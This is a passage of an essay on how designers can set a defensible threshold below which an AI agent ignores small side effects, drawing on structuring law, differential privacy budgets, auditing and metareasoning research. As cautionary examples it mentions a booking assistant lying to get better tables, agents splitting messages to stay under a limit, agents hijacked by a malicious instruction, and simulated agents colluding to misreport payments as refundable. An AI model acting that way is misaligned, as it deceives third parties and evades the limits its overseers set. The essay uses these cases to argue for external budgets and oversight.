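The purpose of splitting is hard to prove, and people whose money appears to be legal can get caught just below a threshold. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) examined a random sample of cases from 2012 to 2014 in which investigators had seized money for structuring. The report is by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees America's tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service. In 252 of the 278 cases where the source of the money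 was clear (91%), it found no evidence that the money came from crime or that the owner had used it for one. Of those 252 cases, 210 involved businesses, typically cash-heavy ones such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

Investigators identified tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million. Some of the owners may well have split their deposits to avoid reports, which is an offence even when the money is legally earned. But the investigators had relied mainly on the pattern of deposits, and in most cases they asked the owners about it only after seizing the money. In 54 cases the owners gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that anyone had considered it. The IRS stopped pursuing such cases in October 2014, except in special circumstances.

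A pattern of amounts just below a threshold is weak evidence of deliberate splitting, because a shop that takes $9,000 in cash every day will deposit $9,000 every day, whatever the reporting threshold is. The problem is worse with an AI agent, which may have learned to send short messages by trial and error and have no purpose in keeping them short.

Unlike the IRS, designers can change the threshold and see how behavior responds. If they lower the assistant's limit from five seconds to three and its messages shrink to fit, the limit is affecting their length, whether or not the assistant intends it. If the messages stay the same length, they were probably short for some other reason. This test requires running the assistant many times under different limits, on tasks where it can gain by splitting.

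## How could an AI agent set a cutoff it can defend?

Designers can test whether a cutoff changes their agent's behaviour, but they need another way to decide where to set it. The procedure below combines rules from law, auditing and radiation safety with recent proposals for AI agents. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. List the effects to which no cutoff applies.
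2. Fix a total allowance for a stated population and period.
3. Estimate how many acts will share the allowance and how strongly their effects are correlated, then derive a cutoff for each act.
4. Sort effects into three levels: ignore, record without acting, and weigh in full.
5. Avoid even a negligible harm when avoiding it is free.
6. Track the total, and lower the cutoff as the allowance fills.

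### Acts that are never too small

Suppose the booking assistant tells a restaurant that it is the customer's birthday, because birthday guests get better tables. The restaurant loses a slice of cake at most. But if the designers allow lies of that size, no restaurant can rely on anything the assistant writes. The first step is therefore to specify that the cutoff doesn't apply to deception, theft or deliberate breaches of people's rights, however small.

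A rule without a minimum is simple to apply, and under it an agent gains nothing by splitting a lie into smaller ones. But the rule can't cover every act that might deceive or injure someone, because every act might. Adler notes that his own driving has at least a one-in-a-million chance of killing both a pedestrian and himself, so an absolute ban on such risks would stop much innocent activity. The list should cover what an agent does knowingly and leave ordinary risks, such as the chance that an honest message will confuse its reader, to the later steps.

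A cutoff is harder to apply to trivial breaches of law. Suppose a city requires every automated message to state that software sent it. One missing notice does no harm, and a court might excuse a clerk who forgot it. But an assistant that treats the rule as trivial will leave out the notice a million times a day, and would fail Sir William Scott's test of whether the public would suffer if the practice continued. An agent should therefore not use its cutoff to excuse a breach it knows about.

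An agent can still read laws sensibly, as judges do when they decide that Parliament did not mean a law to cover a trivial case. But it may favour whichever reading helps its task, so it should refer doubtful cases to a person. If it breaks a rule by accident, it should record the breach and correct it.

### A budget for tiny leaks

The second step fixes a total, and statisticians already have a working system for doing this. Differential privacy is a method of publishing statistics about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about a single member. Every published number leaks a little. If a village reports 41 people with diabetes one month and 42 the next, and only one person has moved in, everyone knows that person's diagnosis. The statistician therefore adds random noise to each number, and measures the leak that remains with a quantity called ε (epsilon):

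*chance of any answer with a person's record ≤ e^ε × its chance without that record*

The same limit applies the other way round. The constant *e* is about 2.718, so if ε is 0.01, one person's record can change the chance of any answer by at most about 1%. Adding more noise makes ε smaller.

Leaks from the same data add up. Under the simplest rule, which Near, Darais and colleagues explain in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, two releases with leaks of ε₁ and ε₂ leak ε₁ + ε₂ in total. A thousand releases at 0.01 each therefore total 10, and *e*¹⁰ is about 22,000, so many leaks of 1% can leave almost no protection.

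Suppose a hospital sets a privacy budget of 1 and deducts 0.1 for each question it answers about how many patients have some condition. It stops after ten questions, and with a standard kind of noise added, each answer is off by about ten patients on average. If it deducted 0.01 per question instead, it could answer a hundred questions, but each answer would be off by about 100 patients on average. The hospital doesn't need to decide whether a leak is too small to count, because it deducts every leak from the budget.

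The US census used this method in 2020. *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021) gives a total of 19.61 for the data used to draw electoral districts, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing. A trial version had used 12.2, but a policy committee raised the total after data users asked for more accurate figures.

By the formula above, an ε of 19.61 allows a factor of more than 300 million. The formula gives a worst case, and the bureau used a variant of the definition, but the example shows that a budget can be loose.

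The accounts can also overstate or understate the privacy loss. Su, Su and Wang (2024), in *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private*, calculated that cautious accounting had left between 8.5% and 13.76% of the budget unused at each geographical level. According to *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022), the bureau published some exact figures, such as each state's total population, and left them out of the accounts as a matter of policy. The budget therefore didn't limit what those figures revealed.

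A booking assistant's designers can use the same arithmetic, but without the mathematical guarantee. A statistician can prove the maximum size of a leak because she chooses the noise, while the designers can only estimate how long a receptionist takes to read a message. They also have to decide what total is tolerable. A limit of ten hours of strangers' time a day is a judgment, but stating it lets other people dispute it, which is an advantage over a five-second cutoff that leaves the total unstated.

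A limit on the total may not prevent a serious excess in one place. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring the risks of AI systems, divides a risk budget among data, hardware and models, and warns that unused budget in one can offset an excess in another. The assistant could stay within its total limit of ten hours a day while taking up 17 minutes of one receptionist's time. Its designers should add a limit for each person, such as one minute a day.

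### From ten hours to 0.036 seconds

The third step divides the allowance by the number of acts that share it. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so with a million bookings a day:

*cutoff per booking = 36,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.036 seconds*

The needless one-second message is about 28 times the 0.036-second limit, so the assistant can't ignore it. The limit applies to the total of all the effects that the assistant ignores in one booking, so if a designer finds four of them, they can average at most 0.009 seconds each.

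This simple division assumes that every day is average. If effects are correlated, some days will be much worse, and the designers need a margin. Let *A* be the allowance, *N* the number of bookings, *s* the spread of the ignored effects from one booking to the next, and *r* the correlation between bookings. When *N* is large, a margin of two standard deviations gives roughly:

*average effect the agent may ignore = A/N − 2 × s × √r*

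Suppose *s* is a tenth of a second. With no correlation, the margin is almost zero and the cutoff stays close to 0.036 seconds. With a correlation of 0.01, the cutoff falls to 0.016 seconds, and above about 0.03 the agent can't ignore any effect. The formula also assumes that daily totals follow a bell curve. A hidden fault that spoils every booking at once would violate that assumption, so the designers need a separate limit on the worst day.

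Correlation is hard to estimate before release, but assuming it is low would be unwise. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) examined records of agents that met the same malicious instruction while working on different tasks. On average, 84% of the agents took the same kind of outside action, such as sending a message or making a payment.

Both the allowance and the unit of account can change the answer for a one-second message. The table ignores correlation.

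| Allowance | Bookings that share it | Cutoff per booking | Is one second below it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours a day in total | 1,000,000 | 0.036 seconds | no |
| 300 hours a day in total | 1,000,000 | 1.08 seconds | yes |
| 10 hours a year in total | 365,000,000 | 0.0001 seconds | no |
| 10 hours a day for each of 100 companies | 10,000 each | 3.6 seconds | yes |
| 1 minute a day for each receptionist | 5 at a small restaurant | 12 seconds | yes |
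| 1 minute a day for each receptionist | 1,000 at a popular one | 0.06 seconds | no |

The 100 companies in the fourth row together handle the same million bookings as the single service in the first row. Each company may ignore the message, although their messages together still take up 278 hours of strangers' time a day. The designers should therefore state the unit of account along with the cutoff, and use the largest unit for which someone can count the acts.

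### Ignore, record or weigh

Being above the cutoff doesn't forbid an act. It means that the agent has to compare the effect with whatever the act achieves. The fourth step adds a middle level, much as auditors list errors that are neither clearly trivial nor material. A designer might divide the 0.036 seconds like this:

| Level | Share per booking | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0.006 seconds | odd wording puzzles one receptionist in 1,000 for four seconds |
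| Record without acting | 0.03 seconds | a spam filter stops 99 copies of a notice in 100, and the other takes two seconds to delete |
| Weigh in full | anything larger | a second confirmation takes one second to read |

The assistant can't measure an effect to decide whether it is worth measuring, so designers have to assign types of effect to the lowest level in advance and check samples later. They can also count the full 0.006 seconds for every booking, or 6,000 seconds a day, whether or not anyone was puzzled.

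*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to price agents' actions. It charges for an action only if the action changes something on an agreed list, such as a database or a third party's messages, and the agent cannot freely undo the change within agreed limits of time and cost. It does not charge for an agent's private reasoning. As a cutoff, this test is simpler than estimating seconds, and it would count every email. But it would miss any harm the parties forgot to list.

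Logs take up storage and staff time, and they may contain private information about customers. But they can reveal a bias of a hundredth of a second that nobody could see in a single booking.

The designers should also publish the cutoff below which the agent ignores effects instead of recording them. An AUASB standard requires Australian auditors to document the amount below which they treat errors as clearly trivial. Without that number, nobody could check later whether the cutoff was too high.

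### When is another look worth its cost?

An agent that weighs an effect in full still has to decide how long to think about it. Information is valuable only if it might change the choice. Its greatest possible value, known as the value of perfect information, is:

*average result if the agent knew the facts before choosing − expected result of the best choice now*

Suppose a confirmation message prevents a lost booking at one restaurant in 200, which saves the guest 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds. A receptionist at any of the restaurants takes one second to read it. If the assistant always sends the message, the average gain is 1,200/200 − 1, or 5 seconds per booking. If the assistant knew which restaurants needed the message, it would send it only to them, and the average gain would be 1,199/200, or 5.995 seconds. Finding out is therefore worth at most 0.995 seconds per booking, so the assistant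 shouldn't ring the restaurant to ask. If the answer would hold for the restaurant's next 1,000 bookings, it would be worth up to 995 seconds, and a one-minute call would be sensible.

Research on *rational metareasoning* applies this idea to thinking. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each step of a game program's search as an action that has a value and takes time. To keep the calculation short, they valued each step as if it were the last one before the program moved. Their program soundly beat a standard search method at the board game Othello while examining significantly fewer positions.

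Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, proved a limit on how long such an agent should think on average:

*expected number of steps ≤ value of perfect information ÷ cost of one step*

If a step of computing is as great a loss as a tenth of a second of someone's time, the assistant should spend no more than ten steps on average on the useful confirmation. A single case may take more. In an example from Hay and colleagues, the evidence keeps cancelling out, so even the best policy occasionally computes for longer than the decision is worth.

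Russell and Wefald's shortcut treats each step as the last, which they acknowledged is untenable in general. Hay and colleagues explain that it tends to stop an agent too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one step. This flaw matters for small effects. Suppose a message would save someone 10 seconds but might have three separate side effects, each equally likely to take 0 or 4 seconds. The expected gain is 10 − 6 = 4 seconds, so the assistant plans to send the message.

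Checking only one side effect can't change that plan, because even if that effect does waste 4 seconds, the expected gain is still 2 seconds. But there is a one-in-eight chance that all three are harmful, and the message would then waste 2 seconds more than it saved. Checking all three is therefore worth a quarter of a second, while checking any one alone is worth nothing. An agent that values each check separately won't make any of them. Glover's bandits made the same mistake when they judged the theft of each bean separately.

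The true value of a computation lies between the value of one step and the value of perfect information, here between 0 and a quarter of a second. Calculating it exactly is too hard in general, so in *Learning to select computations*, Lieder, Callaway and colleagues (2017) use these bounds and train a program to estimate the value from experience.

But deciding how much to think also takes thought. Adler made the same complaint about economic theories of information. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) agree that deciding how much to think is often harder than the original problem. They propose choosing the best *program* for the available computer and the situations it will face, instead of the best amount of thought for each decision. This supports having the booking assistant's designers set its cutoff once, although they too have limited time and may choose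 a poor program.

Current models need some help with this. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* that longer reasoning is often unrelated to getting the right answer. They also found that models have an implicit sense of when to stop, but the usual way of generating text obscures it. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), agents built on three leading models did better on four benchmarks when they had an explicit step for choosing what to work on next. Both papers measured task success, so the results may not carry over to noticing side effects.

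### Harm that costs nothing to avoid

The fifth step extends the tie-breaker from Lundgren and Stefánsson's playground paint example to everything an agent does. If the agent knows about a negligible harm and can avoid it without giving anything up, it should. This rule removes the needless confirmation, whichever allowance in the table the agent uses.

The rule doesn't cover cases in which avoiding the harm requires a small sacrifice. Adler suspects that any procedure with a cutoff will sometimes choose an option that everyone affected likes less. Suppose one version of a message takes strangers an extra 0.03 seconds on average but saves the customer 0.01 seconds. An assistant that ignores the 0.03 seconds will send that version, even though the other would waste less time overall.

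A cutoff on the *expected* effect limits this kind of mistake. If every option's ignored harm lies between zero and *c*, the option the agent chooses is at most *c* worse than the best one. Over *N* acts, the total loss is at most *N × c*, which is the allowance. The violations of dominance remain, but in the booking case they waste at most ten hours a day if the estimates are right. A cutoff on probability alone doesn't limit the loss, because an unlikely harm can be arbitrarily large.

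### Lowering the cutoff as the allowance fills

The last step replaces a fixed cutoff with one that depends on what is left:

*current cutoff = remaining allowance ÷ expected remaining acts*

Suppose that by mid-afternoon the assistant has made 600,000 of the day's million bookings and used 30,000 of its 36,000 seconds. The remaining 6,000 seconds have to cover the other 400,000 bookings, so the cutoff falls from 0.036 to 0.015 seconds. If no seconds are left, the assistant has to weigh every effect it would otherwise ignore.

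*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) distinguishes two ways to keep such an account. A *filter* stops the work before it exceeds a preset budget, while an *odometer* only shows how much information has leaked so far. A new assistant might begin with an odometer, because its designers don't yet know what total to expect on a normal day. An agent chooses its later acts based on its earlier ones, which makes some privacy accounts less exact. *DDUO* (2021), which describes software for tracking privacy budgets, explains that simply adding up the losses avoids this problem.

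Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested a shared budget in a simulation of AI agents that buy supplies for one company. Each agent could spend up to $50,000 on an order, and the company was willing to risk losing $250,000 a day on purchases it could not fully undo. A sudden price rise then gave every agent the same reason to buy.

| Control | Number of agents | Average loss, as a multiple of the company's limit |
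|---|---|---|
| Limits on each agent only | 50 | 2.4 |
| Limits on each agent only | 200 | 9.7 |
| Limits on each agent only | 1,000 | 48 |
| Shared budget | 10 to 1,000 | about 0.48 |

With 50 agents, every purchase passed the separate limits, but the company exceeded its total limit in all 300 runs. It never did so with the shared budget. An emergency stop that halted the agents once losses reached the limit was less effective, because it acted only after the purchases had gone through. When reports of losses arrived late, the losses reached 2.2 times the limit.

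The shared budget charged each purchase 52% of its price, which was more than the company would lose in 95% of cases. The average loss was only 25%, so the total loss stayed at about half the limit. The drawback of this caution was that the budget allowed only 14% of the purchases prompted by the price rise, and once it was used up, ordinary orders had to wait for the next period. Giving each group of agents its own smaller budget prevented one group from using up everyone's share.

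Wrong charges were the main weakness. When the system charged half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. When it charged four times too much, agents could complete only 5% of the business they proposed, which was wasteful but easy to notice. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore recommend erring on the high side. Even charges that were right on an ordinary day could be too low when losses were correlated. If the price rise also made refunds much smaller, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, while the account still showed the company within its budget.

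These results come from a simulation with large purchases, not from real agents with one-second effects. They do suggest that keeping the account takes little computing time. Reserving and confirming a charge took 2.6 microseconds on one computer, or under three seconds for a million charges, though a permanent record shared between computers would take longer.

An agent needs a fallback when a charge exceeds its remaining budget. In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) proposes that software price each action, and compare it with a safe default, before the agent takes it. If the price exceeds the remaining reserve, the software can switch to a milder action or ask a person. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler let a person approve exceptions but record them in a separate account, so that they don't enlarge the budget unnoticed.

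If the cutoff falls during the day, the assistant may ignore an effect in the morning and weigh the same effect in the afternoon. That would be a poor way to treat customers who have a right to equal service. It is easier to defend for effects that are nearly worthless, and designers can reduce the inconsistency by forecasting the day's bookings well.

### Who should set the allowance?

The agent knows most about the individual case, but it has the weakest claim to set its own limit, because it may have learned to favour its task or somebody may have hijacked it. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler never let the model decide how much an action counts against the limit. In their simulation, when colluding agents passed off final payments as refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. An agent can report an effect that its designers missed and ask for a stricter limit, but it shouldn't be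 able to loosen one itself.

The model's developer can see and correct what all copies of the model do, but it may not know how receptionists work, and it profits when the agent does more. The company that deploys the booking service knows its customers and how many bookings it handles each day, but it sees only its own share of the total. If the company sets the allowance alone, it can also keep raising it as the business grows.

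A regulator can represent people outside the transaction and add up the effects of competing companies, but it is slow, as the customs limit for small parcels showed. Publicly chosen budgets also depend on politics. A 2026 order from the Trump administration bans the Census Bureau from adding noise to its statistics, so the bureau may publish less data, as Wang reports in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

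The recent proposals mostly leave the choice to the companies involved. Chen's safe default is part of a contract, as are the thresholds for what counts as reversible in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime*. This is reasonable when a company risks its own money, but much harder to justify when the risk falls on the receptionist, who never signed the contract. Adler argues that people are compensated for a risk by the benefit they get from it, not by the fact that others bear the same risk. A restaurant may accept some extra messages because a booking service brings it customers, but a person whose phone number the assistant has confused with the restaurant's gets no benefit in return.

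The most defensible arrangement would divide responsibility for the cutoff among several parties. Where many companies' agents affect the same strangers, a regulator or an industry body that includes those strangers would set the total effect allowed. Developers would divide that total among the services that use their models and publish how much each service had used. A deploying company could choose a stricter limit but not a looser one, and the agent would apply whatever limit it was given. For the booking assistant, restaurants would help decide whether ten hours a day was the right total, and the agent would stop messaging any receptionist who asked it to.
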